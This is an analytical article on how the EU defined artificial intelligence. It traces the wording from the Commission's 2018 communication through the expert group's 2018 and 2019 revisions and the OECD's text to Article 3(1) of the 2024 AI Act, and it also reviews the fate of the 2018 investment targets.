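# The European Commission's 2018 communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" and its definition of AI

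## April 2018: the EU's AI strategy and its one-sentence definition

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* launched the European Union's strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission, the EU's executive body, published the policy paper on 25 April 2018 as COM(2018) 237. Most of its 19 pages are about investment, skills and ethics, but a box on the first page, headed "What is artificial intelligence?", defines AI in a single sentence. An expert group rewrote that sentence in December 2018 and again in April 2019, and since 2024 the EU has had a legally binding definition in its AI Act.

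"Artificial Intelligence for Europe" is a communication, a policy statement that the Commission adopts alone and sends to the other EU institutions to explain its views on a subject and what it plans to do. It is not legally binding. A regulation, by contrast, is a law that applies in every member state without any further national law. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, normally adopt it together on a proposal from the Commission. Regulations open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles that follow, but a recital creates no duties by itself. A definition in an article of a regulation can therefore decide who has to comply with the law, but the 2018 definition has no such effect, and it would be unfair to judge it as if it did.

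### Where the strategy came from

On 19 October 2017 the European Council (2017), the body in which the EU's heads of state or government meet, called for "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends" and invited the Commission to present a European approach to AI by early 2018. The bullet point containing this request, one of nine on building a "Digital Europe", also covered blockchain. The leaders asked for a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards as well, so the request already combined industrial ambition with ethics.

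On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy came out, Norway and 24 of the EU's then 28 member states signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania are missing from the Communication's list of signatories. They evidently joined later, because the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published that December, counts all member states as signatories. It also notes that signing was voluntary.

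### Three aims and a EUR 20 billion target

The Commission aimed to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity and its uptake of AI, prepare for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework.

The Commission admitted that Europe was behind. By the estimates it cited, private investment in AI in 2016 was EUR 12.1-18.6 billion in North America and EUR 6.5-9.7 billion in Asia, but only EUR 2.4-3.2 billion in Europe. Public and private spending on AI research and development (R&D) in the EU was an estimated EUR 4-5 billion in 2017. To boost capacity and uptake, the Commission wanted to raise this to at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020, and then to more than EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade.

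The 2020 figure is a total for the three years 2018 to 2020, or about EUR 7 billion a year. The Commission's own share was EUR 1.5 billion from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, an increase of around 70%. It expected this money to draw in another EUR 2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry. The remaining EUR 16 billion or so had to come from national governments and companies, and the Commission could not order them to spend it.

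The Commission's plans for social and economic change were more modest because member states control education and labour policy. It promised retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, digital skills traineeships and better forecasts of labour market changes.

In the communication, the Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018. By mid-2019, it would issue guidance on the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers pay for damage from defective products, and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules. It did not propose an AI law, but would monitor developments and review existing law "if necessary". According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, industry groups and trade unions received the communication relatively well, while the consumer organisation BEUC wanted more concrete action on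 liability and safety.

### How the targets fared

On paper, the EU comfortably beat its headline investment target. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the strategy's results in a special report, published in Dutch as *EU-ambitie op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2024). It put AI investment in the EU at EUR 8.2 billion in 2018, EUR 12.5 billion in 2019 and EUR 16 billion in 2020, almost EUR 37 billion in all. But in the categories with comparable American data, the US lead over the EU widened from EUR 4.3 billion to EUR 10.5 billion over the same years.

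These figures also count different things. The starting point of EUR 4-5 billion covered R&D alone, and the Commission said it wanted to increase "this investment". The later estimates cover much more. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report from the Commission's own services, put AI investment in 2020 at EUR 12.7-16 billion. Only 30% of that was R&D. Skills, mainly the pay of specialists, made up 34%, data and equipment 29%, and intangible assets such as brands and design 7%. Thirty per cent of EUR 16 billion is EUR 4.8 billion, about the same as R&D investment before the strategy began. The two estimates use different methods, and the later one leaves out the United Kingdom, so this does not prove that R&D stood still. But the broader count makes the EUR 37 billion poor evidence that the EU met the target as the Commission wrote it.

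The European Court of Auditors similarly complained that the Commission had no documented assessment to justify the targets, did not specify how to measure them, and never updated them after 2018. The court called the targets "too vague and outdated" in its English summary.

The Commission nearly met its target for the money it controlled itself, providing EUR 1.4 billion of the promised EUR 1.5 billion. For 2021 and 2022, the European Court of Auditors found EUR 1.4 billion of EU spending against a target of EUR 2 billion, but the European Commission (2024) replied that the sum was more than EUR 3 billion. The figures probably differ partly because the two were counting different things. The auditors added up signed grants, which they identified by looking for terms such as "deep learning" in project titles, whereas the Commission counted the money mobilised in its calls for proposals and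 used its own system for tagging AI projects.

Coordination with the member states was weaker still. The EU's AI plans placed no binding obligations on national governments, and the Commission could not establish what each would contribute. Only ten countries had published a national AI strategy by the June 2019 deadline, and five of those had done so before the coordinated plan existed. The Commission replied that the plan had clearly worked, since 23 member states eventually had a strategy, some of them late. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023.

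Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) describes a shift in EU policy language since then from ethics and rights to sovereignty. It also describes a larger target, set in February 2025, of mobilising EUR 200 billion. The European Commission published a successor to the 2018 strategy, the *Apply AI Strategy*, in October 2025.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Communication says that AI "refers to systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking ...". This definition appears in a box. None of the Communication's 69 footnotes is attached to the box, and the Commission named no source for the wording.

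The word "systems" is very broad. Read literally, the definition's conditions all apply to a cat hunting mice, and only the word "artificial" in the term itself excludes the cat.

The phrase "intelligent behaviour" looks circular, because it explains intelligence with the word "intelligent". How serious this is depends on how one reads the word "by". If the Commission meant that analysing an environment and acting on it is intelligent behaviour, the definition is not circular, but it is very broad. It would include a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating, without anyone's help, to keep the room at 20 degrees. If intelligent behaviour is a further condition, the thermostat is excluded, but one then needs a test for intelligence, which the Commission did not provide. Nothing else in the paper settles which reading is right. The verb "display" does make clear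 that a system qualifies by what it does, whatever technique it uses and whether or not it understands anything.

In the phrase "analysing their environment", the environment need not be physical. The Commission wrote in the box that AI can be "purely software-based" and act "in the virtual world", and listed voice assistants, image analysis software, search engines, and speech and face recognition as examples. It also mentioned blocking email spam, where the environment is the incoming mail. Later in the paper, the Commission called data "the way the algorithm learns about and interacts with its environment", which is consistent with "environment" meaning whatever the system receives data about.

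"Taking actions" can be read just as loosely. A spam filter acts by moving a message out of the inbox, but the box also includes software that translates or writes subtitles, which only produces text. On the same page, the Commission described AI that helps Danish emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from the sound of a caller's voice, and AI that helps Austrian radiologists find tumours. In both cases the software informs a person, who then decides what to do. If giving information counts as an action, it is hard to think of useful software that doesn't take actions.

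The definition also requires "some degree of autonomy", which presumably means any amount above zero. The Commission did not explain what the system is autonomous from, or how anyone would measure the degree. Autonomy matters far more in the chapter on safety and liability, where the Commission gave "autonomous decision-making" as a reason to reconsider established legal rules, because advanced robots and connected products might act in ways that nobody envisaged when they first went into operation. This worry about unpredictability hardly applies to a subtitle generator, and the paper does not try to connect it to the autonomy in the definition.

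Autonomy here does not imply learning, either. According to the box, "many" AI technologies need data to improve their performance, which allows for others that do not, such as a program that follows rules written by human experts. Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission described machine learning, which finds patterns in data and applies them to new data, as "a type of AI".

The definition leaves open whether the "specific goals" are those of the developer, the user or the system itself. The systems given as examples all have a fairly definite job. A general-purpose chatbot, which will attempt almost any task, fits the phrase only if each user request counts as a goal.

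The Commission listed advanced robots, autonomous cars, drones and Internet of Things applications (everyday objects with a network connection) as hardware in which AI "can be embedded". A drone is therefore not automatically AI, and one that a pilot steers entirely by remote control would presumably fall outside the definition, though this is a guess. The box gives about a dozen examples of AI but none of something that is not AI, so it does not show where the category ends.

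### What the definition was for

The sentence was meant to help readers understand the paper. It imposed no duties and set no minimum capability a system had to reach.

The definition does not seem to have guided spending either, judging by how people counted money spent on AI. The European Commission estimated AI spending at EUR 4-5 billion by taking the share of AI in its own research budget for information and communication technologies, around 13%, and assuming that governments and businesses spent a similar share. Evas and colleagues used coefficients derived from patents and publications to estimate how much general spending to attribute to AI. The European Court of Auditors found no systematic labelling of AI projects in the EU programmes of 2014 to 2020, so it searched project titles instead. It also found that the EU had paid for three separate, uncoordinated classifications of types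 of AI.

A loose definition has advantages for a paper of this kind. The Commission wanted companies in every sector to adopt AI, and it expected applications over the next decade "that cannot be imagined today". Wrongly counting a spam filter as AI in a policy paper harms nobody, but a loose definition is a problem for the investment target. The auditors did not blame the definition for their difficulties, but progress towards EUR 20 billion of "AI investment" is hard to check without agreement on what counts as AI.

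The Commission kept the wording for the rest of the year. On 7 December 2018 it published the coordinated plan, which contained 60 measures for the Commission and the member states. The plan's third footnote repeats the definition and the rest of the box almost word for word, including the examples, and attributes them to the April paper. The definition was still in use after the expert group's revisions. In May 2024, after the AI Act had been agreed, the European Court of Auditors opened its report by saying that no generally accepted definition of AI exists, and then gave the Commission's 2018 definition.

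## December 2018 to April 2019: how the expert group rewrote the definition

Applications for the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence closed on 9 April 2018, about two weeks before the Communication came out, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Commission picked 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society. It asked them to recommend policy, propose ethics guidelines, and steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum for anyone interested in AI. The Commission did not ask the group to define AI, but the group needed a definition for its other work and wrote one.

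The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *A definition of AI* appeared on 18 December 2018. The group called its description of the field "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art", meant to record the common understanding behind its own reports and give non-experts a place to start. Commission staff helped prepare the paper, but it presents the group's views, not an official position of the Commission. In *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its web page for the paper, the European Commission wrote that the document "expands" the definition in the Communication, though the group kept little of the original sentence.

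The group published another revision of its definition on 8 April 2019, along with its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, justifiably called the new definition "lengthy".

### From intelligence to rationality

The group quoted the Communication's definition, then objected that its central idea, intelligence, is "a vague concept" in both machines and humans, even though psychologists, biologists and neuroscientists have long studied it. AI researchers therefore mostly work with rationality, which the group defined as the ability to choose the best action to achieve a goal, given certain criteria to optimise and the available resources. It acknowledged that rationality is only one part of intelligence.

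The complaint about vagueness was old. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) collects definitions going back to 1955, many of which explain artificial intelligence by reference to human intelligence, which is no easier to define. In 1998 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson defined AI, "somewhat circularly" by his own account, as concerned with intelligent behaviour in artefacts. He resolved the circularity by specifying that such behaviour involves perception, reasoning, learning, communicating and acting in complex environments. The Commission's definition gives much less detail, describing intelligent behaviour in terms of "analysing" and "taking actions".

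The expert group turned to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for its alternative. Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI into four approaches, according to whether the standard is human or ideal performance and whether it applies to thinking or behaviour. *What is "AI"?*, by Zanol, Buchelt and colleagues, explains each approach. A machine acts humanly if it passes the Turing test, which requires it to communicate as a person would, and it thinks humanly if its internal process resembles ours. Thinking rationally means reaching correct conclusions by formal logic, which works poorly with uncertain information and needs more and more computing power as problems grow. Acting rationally requires only that the machine do the right thing, whether by logic, learning or both. The expert group's definition of rationality falls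 under this fourth approach.

Defining AI in terms of rationality is a partial improvement. Once someone has fixed a goal and a way of scoring results, we can check whether one action beats another without any theory of the mind. But for Russell and Norvig, a system is rational if it does the "right thing", given what it knows, and a thermostat easily passes that test. If a thermostat is not AI, some other part of the definition has to exclude it.

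### The floor-cleaning system

According to the expert group, an AI system achieves rationality by perceiving its environment through sensors, reasoning about what it perceives, deciding on the best action, and carrying it out through actuators, the parts that act on the world. The group credited this model to the Communication's first sentence, although that sentence mentioned neither reasoning nor a best action.

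The group's running example is a system that cleans the floor of a room when the floor is dirty. The sensor is a camera that photographs the floor. To a machine, the photograph is a sequence of 0s and 1s, so the reasoning module first has to interpret it to determine whether the floor is clean. It then chooses the best action, which is to start cleaning if the floor is dirty and to stay still otherwise. The actuator is a signal that switches on a vacuum cleaner. Cleaning changes the floor, so the system has to take another photograph before it decides again.

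None of this has to happen in the physical world. The group counted a keyboard or a website as a sensor, and software as an actuator. It also recognised that real systems do not always find the best action because they run short of time or computing power, a limitation known as bounded rationality.

The system described so far is rational, but it does not learn from its actions. If the vacuum cleaner cannot remove a wine stain, the system keeps photographing and vacuuming it. A "learning rational system", as the group called it, would check the floor after cleaning, detect that the action had failed, and change how it makes decisions.

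This is narrower than the usual meaning of learning. To teach the system to recognise dirt, engineers would show a neural network, a web of small processing units with weighted connections, many photographs labelled "clean" or "dirty". They would adjust the weights until the network's answers matched the labels as closely as possible, and then test it on new photographs. If they installed the network with its weights fixed, the system would have learned from data but would not be a learning system in the group's sense, because it would not adapt to the results of its own actions.

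### What changed in the wording

The table compares the main phrases in the Commission's sentence with those in the expert group's two versions. The group dropped "intelligent behaviour" and "autonomy" in December 2018 and did not bring them back in April 2019.

| | Communication, April 2018 | Expert group, December 2018 | Expert group, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "systems" | "systems designed by humans" | "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans" |
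| Goal | "specific goals" | "a complex goal" | "a complex goal" |
| Input | "analysing their environment" | "perceiving their environment", interpreting data | the same, but "through data acquisition" |
| Processing | – | "reasoning on the knowledge" | "reasoning on the knowledge, or processing the information" |
| Result | "taking actions" | "deciding the best action(s)", by "pre-defined parameters" | "deciding the best action(s)" |
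| Intelligence | "intelligent behaviour" | – | – |
| Autonomy | "some degree of autonomy" | – | – |
| Technique | – | – | "use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model" |
| Adapting to results | – | optional | optional |

The phrase "designed by humans" now excludes animals, such as a cat hunting mice. In April 2019 the group added a footnote to the phrase, saying that people may also use AI techniques to optimise their designs. This covers a system that an engineer designs with AI tools more clearly than one that another AI system designs from scratch.

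Read literally, the December text also covers a company, which humans design and which collects data and decides how to reach its goals. One of the textbook definitions that Samoili and colleagues collected counts organisations as agents, along with worms and thermostats. In April the group added a requirement for software, which excluded companies and old-fashioned thermostats that work by bending a strip of metal. Digital thermostats use software, so another part of the definition would have to exclude them.

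The expert group gave no reason for dropping autonomy. The change may not matter much, because "deciding" also excludes the remote-controlled drone, whose pilot makes the decisions. Systems that propose an action and wait for a person to approve it are harder to classify. They have some degree of autonomy, but it is unclear whether they decide anything. The word "given" makes clear whose goals these are, which the Commission had left open. The group explained that humans set the goals of current systems, although some systems have considerable freedom in how they achieve them.

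The April changes to processing and technique mainly made the definition fit machine learning better. "Reasoning on the knowledge" describes a program that applies rules to facts, but "processing the information" is a better description of a neural network, which turns a photograph into a label without explicit reasoning. The new sentence on technique covers both symbolic rules, which are explicit instructions such as "if the floor is dirty, clean it", and numeric models, such as the weights of a network. Under this definition, a program that runs only on hand-written rules can be AI without learning anything, and so can a network that stopped learning before it was installed. The group wrote "either" before the two techniques, which would exclude systems that combine them. It almost certainly didn't intend this, because its own example of a cleaning system could use a network to recognise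 dirt and a rule to decide how to respond.

### Complex goals and best actions

The group never explained what makes a goal complex, and its own example suggests that it applied the word to the wrong thing. Keeping a floor clean is a simple goal, about as complex as keeping a room at 20 degrees, and both systems switch on a machine when a reading is bad. The cleaning system is harder to build because it has to get its reading from a photograph. If a simple dust sensor replaced the camera, the goal would stay the same, but hardly anything would be left that one would want to call AI. Nilsson put the complexity in the environment, which seems more accurate, though nobody has said how complex an environment has to be either. "Complex goal" therefore mostly replaces one vague term with another. It gives a reader who already believes that thermostats are not AI a phrase to cite, but it would not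 help much in a dispute.

The phrase "best action" suits a robot or a chess program, but much AI software only predicts something or produces text. One can stretch the phrase to cover such software by treating the output as the action and accuracy as the goal, so that a translation program "acts" by printing the sentence it rates highest. This works reasonably well for translation but less well for a chatbot writing a poem, where there may be no best next word and the software often picks among likely words partly at random. It is also awkward for software that looks for tumours, because the important decision is whether to treat the patient, and a doctor makes it.

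Taken literally, "best" also excludes systems that choose badly. The group knew that machine learning always has some error, and it discussed bounded rationality in the body of its paper, but it left both out of the definition. This does no harm in a shared vocabulary, but it would be perverse in a law, because the maker of a faulty system could argue that the fault put the system outside the rules.

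### Technical function or human likeness

The expert group sided with AI researchers in a disagreement over how to define AI, which Krafft, Young and colleagues measured soon afterwards in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019). They surveyed AI researchers twice, with 98 respondents in May 2019 and 86 in July, and compared the answers with 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. They sorted the definitions by Russell and Norvig's four approaches to AI. In the second survey, 65% of respondents preferred an example definition based on ideal thinking or behaviour to one based on human likeness, whereas 57% of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised likeness to humans. Another 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

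The first survey, in which researchers could write their own definitions, supports the same conclusion (72% chose an ideal standard), but only 18 people wrote one, and the two coders initially agreed on 56% of the classifications. The second survey is better evidence. "Policymakers" is also a loose label for the people who wrote the documents, since these include Microsoft's.

The Commission's 2018 definition was already an exception. Krafft and colleagues used it as their example of a definition based on ideal behaviour, presumably because it mentions achieving goals. By that classification, the expert group made explicit a choice that the Commission had partly made. One could object that "intelligent behaviour" leaves the standard of intelligence unspecified, and a reader could easily take it to mean human intelligence.

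Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from software already in use, such as the programs police use to read number plates or compare photographs of faces. Between 74% and 80% of the researchers in the first survey classified those two technologies as AI, but only 60% said the same of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The expert group's cleaning system thus resembles the one item on the list that really divided the researchers. For policy use, Krafft and colleagues recommended the 2019 definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

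The expert group's paper compares AI with humans outside its definition, where it describes general AI as a system that can do most of what humans can do and narrow AI as one that performs one or a few specific tasks. In 2018 the group regarded all deployed systems as narrow, and it listed common sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose as open problems. The remark about deployed systems is out of date now that a single chatbot can translate, write software and discuss a medical scan. The definition did not age in the same way because it sets no limit on the range of tasks.

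*A.I. go by many names* (2024) argues that common definitions of AI focus on technical properties and neglect its social purpose, and that researchers need a definition covering both. The expert group's definition has the same limitation, so a program that sorts holiday photographs and one that sorts asylum applications can satisfy it in the same way. The group dealt with effects on people in its ethics guidelines. That division is reasonable as long as nobody expects the definition to identify the systems that matter.

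### Who used the new definition

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, adopted the April 2019 text as the starting point for AI Watch, the project that monitors AI in Europe. Samoili and colleagues first reviewed 55 documents: 29 from governments and institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. They found four common features in the definitions: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving specific goals. They chose the expert group's version because they thought it was the most complete, though they admitted that some readers may find it "highly technical". By their own classification, however, the Commission's 2018 definition also has all four features. Virginia Dignum, one of the experts who commented on the study, was also a member of the expert group, so the endorsement was not wholly independent.

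Even this longer definition could not be used to count companies or research projects, so Samoili and colleagues built a classification of AI into fields such as machine learning, computer vision and planning, with a list of keywords for each. They extracted frequent terms from AI journals and company descriptions, used software to group them into topics, and had specialists review the result. In practice, the keywords determine which organisations are counted. Because the classification includes AI ethics and the philosophy of AI, an organisation can be counted without building any system that perceives or decides.

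Samoili and colleagues considered the 2018 sentence a suitable alternative for less technical purposes, such as business surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, based a draft definition on it for its 2021 survey of companies. The draft lists technologies such as speech recognition and refers to systems that "predict, recommend or decide" the best action. It covers the tumour software and restores the reference to autonomy, now in "varying levels". A 2019 report for a Belgian AI strategy quoted the Commission's original definition.

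Norway, which is outside the EU but had signed the April 2018 declaration on AI, preferred the expert group's version and shortened it. *What is AI?*, a chapter of the Norwegian government's national strategy, cites the group as its source and keeps perception, interpretation and the best action. It leaves out "designed by humans" and "complex goal", and states that the definition covers both narrow and general AI. Rule-based programs of the form "if x happens, then do y" handle much of Norway's automated public administration. The government decided that some of them are AI, depending on factors such as the complexity of the rules, but did not say how complex the rules have to be.

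## 2020 to 2024: from a policy definition to a legal one

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published for consultation on 19 February 2020, made a law on AI a real prospect. The Commission concluded that new legislation "may be needed" and wrote that any legal definition would have to be flexible enough for technical progress and precise enough for legal certainty. It called the 2018 sentence its "first definition" of AI, noted that the expert group had "further refined" it, and quoted both versions in full in footnotes.

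The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI then used neither definition. Its introduction described AI, "simply put", as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, which is broad enough to include a spreadsheet. Dignum, Muller and Theodorou (2020) quoted this line in *First analysis of the EU whitepaper on AI* and pointed out that governing AI starts with a clear understanding of what needs governing and why. The Commission gave a better account later in the paper, writing that machine learning algorithms "infer certain patterns" from data, that some continue to learn while in use, and that AI products can act autonomously but humans set their goals. The AI Act later included both inference and learning in use.

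### Parliament's version of the 2018 sentence

The European Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so and attach a draft. On 20 October 2020 it did this twice. Its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) passed by 559 votes to 44, and its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 to 25.

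The draft ethics law that the European Parliament (2020) received from its legal affairs committee defined AI as a system that "displays intelligent behaviour" by analysing and interpreting its environment, among other things, and by taking action, "with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals". A footnote cites page 1 of the Communication as the source and marks the definition as "adapted". The 2018 definition therefore reached a draft law, but the EU never adopted that law.

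In the liability draft, the European Parliament (2020) changed "intelligent behaviour" to "behaviour simulating intelligence". This avoids calling machines intelligent, but one still has to know what intelligence is to recognise a simulation of it. The wording would have mattered because the operator of a high-risk AI system would have owed up to EUR 2 million for a death or injury, even without being at fault.

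Both drafts also defined autonomy, which the Commission had left unexplained in 2018. Under their definition, an autonomous system uses pre-determined instructions "without being limited to such instructions", although its developer's design choices constrain it. In a recital to the liability draft, Parliament suggested that the term "automated decision-making" could avoid the possible ambiguity of "AI", but it kept "AI".

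### April 2021: the OECD's wording and a list of techniques

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Commission wrote that it had taken Parliament's ethics resolution into account, but it did not take over Parliament's definition. It defined an AI system as software that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and produces outputs that affect its surroundings, such as predictions, decisions, recommendations or content. The developer also had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I:

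- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from rules or facts that people have encoded, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

The Commission would have been able to update the list itself, without a new law.

Most of this came from the OECD. Its 2019 recommendation on AI, adopted a month after the expert group published its final definition, describes a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The matching phrase leaves little doubt about the source. Sun, Parker and colleagues also conclude in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that the Commission adapted the OECD's work, and Zanol and colleagues note that the Commission's impact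 assessment refers to it.

It is less clear why the Commission preferred the OECD's wording to its own expert group's. It said it wanted "a single future-proof definition of AI" and cited legal certainty and flexibility in recital 6 of the proposal, but these general aims don't explain why it chose this definition. In recital 12 of the final Act, the lawmakers said they wanted close alignment with international organisations to encourage convergence and wide acceptance. The Commission probably had the same motive in 2021, since companies sell the same software in many countries. The OECD's wording is also easier to apply. One can usually tell whether a program produces a prediction or a recommendation, but people are more likely to disagree about what counts as a "complex goal" or the "best action".

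### The dispute over breadth

Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament, called the proposed definition "technology-neutral". That is an odd term for a definition with a list of techniques attached, although the list excluded very little. Zanol and colleagues argued that, read strictly, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" could cover any searchable database, and "statistical approaches" could cover the significance tests in ordinary scientific studies. The search function on a computer's hard disc might also qualify.

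They also thought the proposal was broader than the expert group's definition because it did not mention systems adapting their behaviour. But the expert group wrote that AI systems "can also" adapt, so adaptation was never a condition, and omitting it did not broaden the definition.

Industry also complained that the definition covered ordinary software. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association, called it "too wide" and objected to treating rather "basic" algorithms as AI. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) warned of significant costs from what they saw as a law on software in general. Boine and Rolnick (2023) write in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that some companies wanted a narrower definition so that their products would escape the safety requirements, while consumer groups wanted the broadest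 one possible.

The critics were right about the wording, but they probably overstated the consequences. Most of the proposed duties applied only to high-risk systems, so a searchable recipe collection could have counted as "AI" and still faced almost no obligations. DIGITALEUROPE replied that companies would have to check whether the law covered their conventional software, which is a real burden, though a smaller one. The broad definition mattered most for simple software used for sensitive tasks. For example, a basic program for ranking job applicants could have faced the full set of requirements.

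There is good evidence that simple software can do serious harm, which matters for how broadly the law should define AI. Boine and Rolnick discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It was mainly a statistical regression, a formula fitted to past cases, using about half a dozen variables such as age and prior arrests. It wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than comparable white defendants. Its seller did not describe it as AI. If the law had covered only machine learning, the seller of such a program could have argued that it was exempt, and the dispute would have been hard to settle because the line between statistics and machine learning is blurry.

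The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose own conception of AI is very broad, warned against narrowing the definition to machine learning. Zanol and colleagues report that at an OECD conference in 2017 she defined intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, and AI as a deliberately created artefact for which someone is responsible. She counted writing as the first example. Few lawmakers would adopt so broad a definition, but a law meant to hold people responsible for what they build has little reason to exempt them because of the technique they used.

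The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued that lawmakers should identify and regulate the particular techniques, uses and capabilities that create risks, instead of relying on a definition of AI. The AI Act partly does this, because much of its regulation depends on a list of high-risk uses. But the list applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, so a program outside the definition is not subject to the high-risk rules even if it does the same job as one inside it.

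### How the list disappeared

National governments began negotiating in the Council of the European Union. In written comments in autumn 2021, one delegation wanted to agree on the scope and the definition before anything else. Another comment was that the word "software" might leave out AI built purely in hardware.

The Council's position of December 2022, which Boine and Rolnick reproduce, replaced "software" with "system" and removed the separate list. It moved machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself and dropped statistics, search and optimisation. The Council said it wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software. The new definition also required "elements of autonomy" and added that the system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives".

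Parliament's definition of June 2023, unlike the Council's, mentioned no techniques. It covered any "machine-based system" designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". A program like COMPAS was more likely to fall under this text than under the Council's, though one could still dispute how autonomous a formula is.

In November 2023, while the two institutions were negotiating, the OECD revised its own definition. It removed the requirement that humans define the objectives, added "content" to the list of outputs, and added references to inference and to adaptiveness after deployment. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act the following month.

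The final Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate ..." and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The article lists no techniques, as Parliament wanted, but keeps the Council's verb "infers". Recital 12 still lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible.

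The lawmakers did not explain in the recital why they had dropped the list. The most likely reason is that they wanted to align the text with the OECD's, which had no list. The list had also worked badly, because its last category most obviously covered ordinary software and any list of techniques needs updating. The definition's breadth is still disputed after the change, and much now depends on what "infers" means.

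Article 3(1) sets no minimum level of capability, so a modest program and the most powerful chatbot can both qualify. The Act deals with highly capable models separately, as general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and Parliament added the chapter on these models during the negotiations. Boine and Rolnick attribute the change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but note that GPT-3, an earlier language model with no single intended purpose, was available before the Commission made its proposal. The Act adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The amount of computation is easier to measure than capability, but is only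 a proxy for it. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024), who compared the three institutions' drafts, had favoured using standardised tests of general-purpose capabilities to identify foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems.

### Comparing the texts

The table compares the EU definitions of 2018 and 2019 with the OECD's and the Act's. The last column shows how the Act relates to the two earlier EU texts. "Textbook" means the similarity probably comes from the model of an agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

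| | Communication, 2018 | Expert group, April 2019 | OECD, 2019 and 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Link to the EU texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "some degree of autonomy" | – | varying levels, in both versions | "varying levels of autonomy" | resemblance |
| Goals | "specific goals" | "a complex goal" | 2019: "human-defined"; 2023: "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | textbook |
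| Environment | the system analyses it | the system perceives it and acts in it | the system influences it | the system can influence it | textbook |
| Adaptation | – | optional | 2019: –; 2023: varies between systems | optional | resemblance |
| Techniques | – | "symbolic rules" or "a numeric model" | – | only in recital 12 | resemblance |
| Outputs | "taking actions" | "best action(s)" | predictions, recommendations, decisions; 2023 adds content | the same four | textbook |
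| Inference | – | "reasoning" or "processing" | 2019: –; 2023: "infers" | "infers" | textbook |

No row in the table documents any influence of the 2018 or 2019 text on Article 3(1). CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, presents the expert group as a source of the legal definition and claims that lawmakers tasked it with developing one. But CMS cites no drafting document that links the group's text to Article 3(1), and the Commission did not include a definition among the group's tasks. The documented link is with the OECD, through the 2021 impact assessment and the reference to international organisations in recital 12.

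Sun and colleagues explain why the texts are still similar. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and traced most of the regulatory and standards definitions to the OECD and, through it, to Russell and Norvig's textbook. The textbook's "agent function" maps everything an agent has perceived through its sensors to an action by its actuators. The OECD's experts acknowledged that they had adapted this model in 2019, calling the mapping "operational logic" and using "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system. The expert group's cleaning system has the same structure, and two committees that start from the same textbook will produce similar definitions without copying each other.

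The OECD changed the model to allow the sensors and actuators to be human. In Sun and colleagues' example of credit-scoring software, the actuator is the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan. This change matters for the Act because it makes it natural to count a recommendation as an output. The 2018 definition left it unclear whether merely informing a person counts as "taking actions", but the Act expressly covers recommendations.

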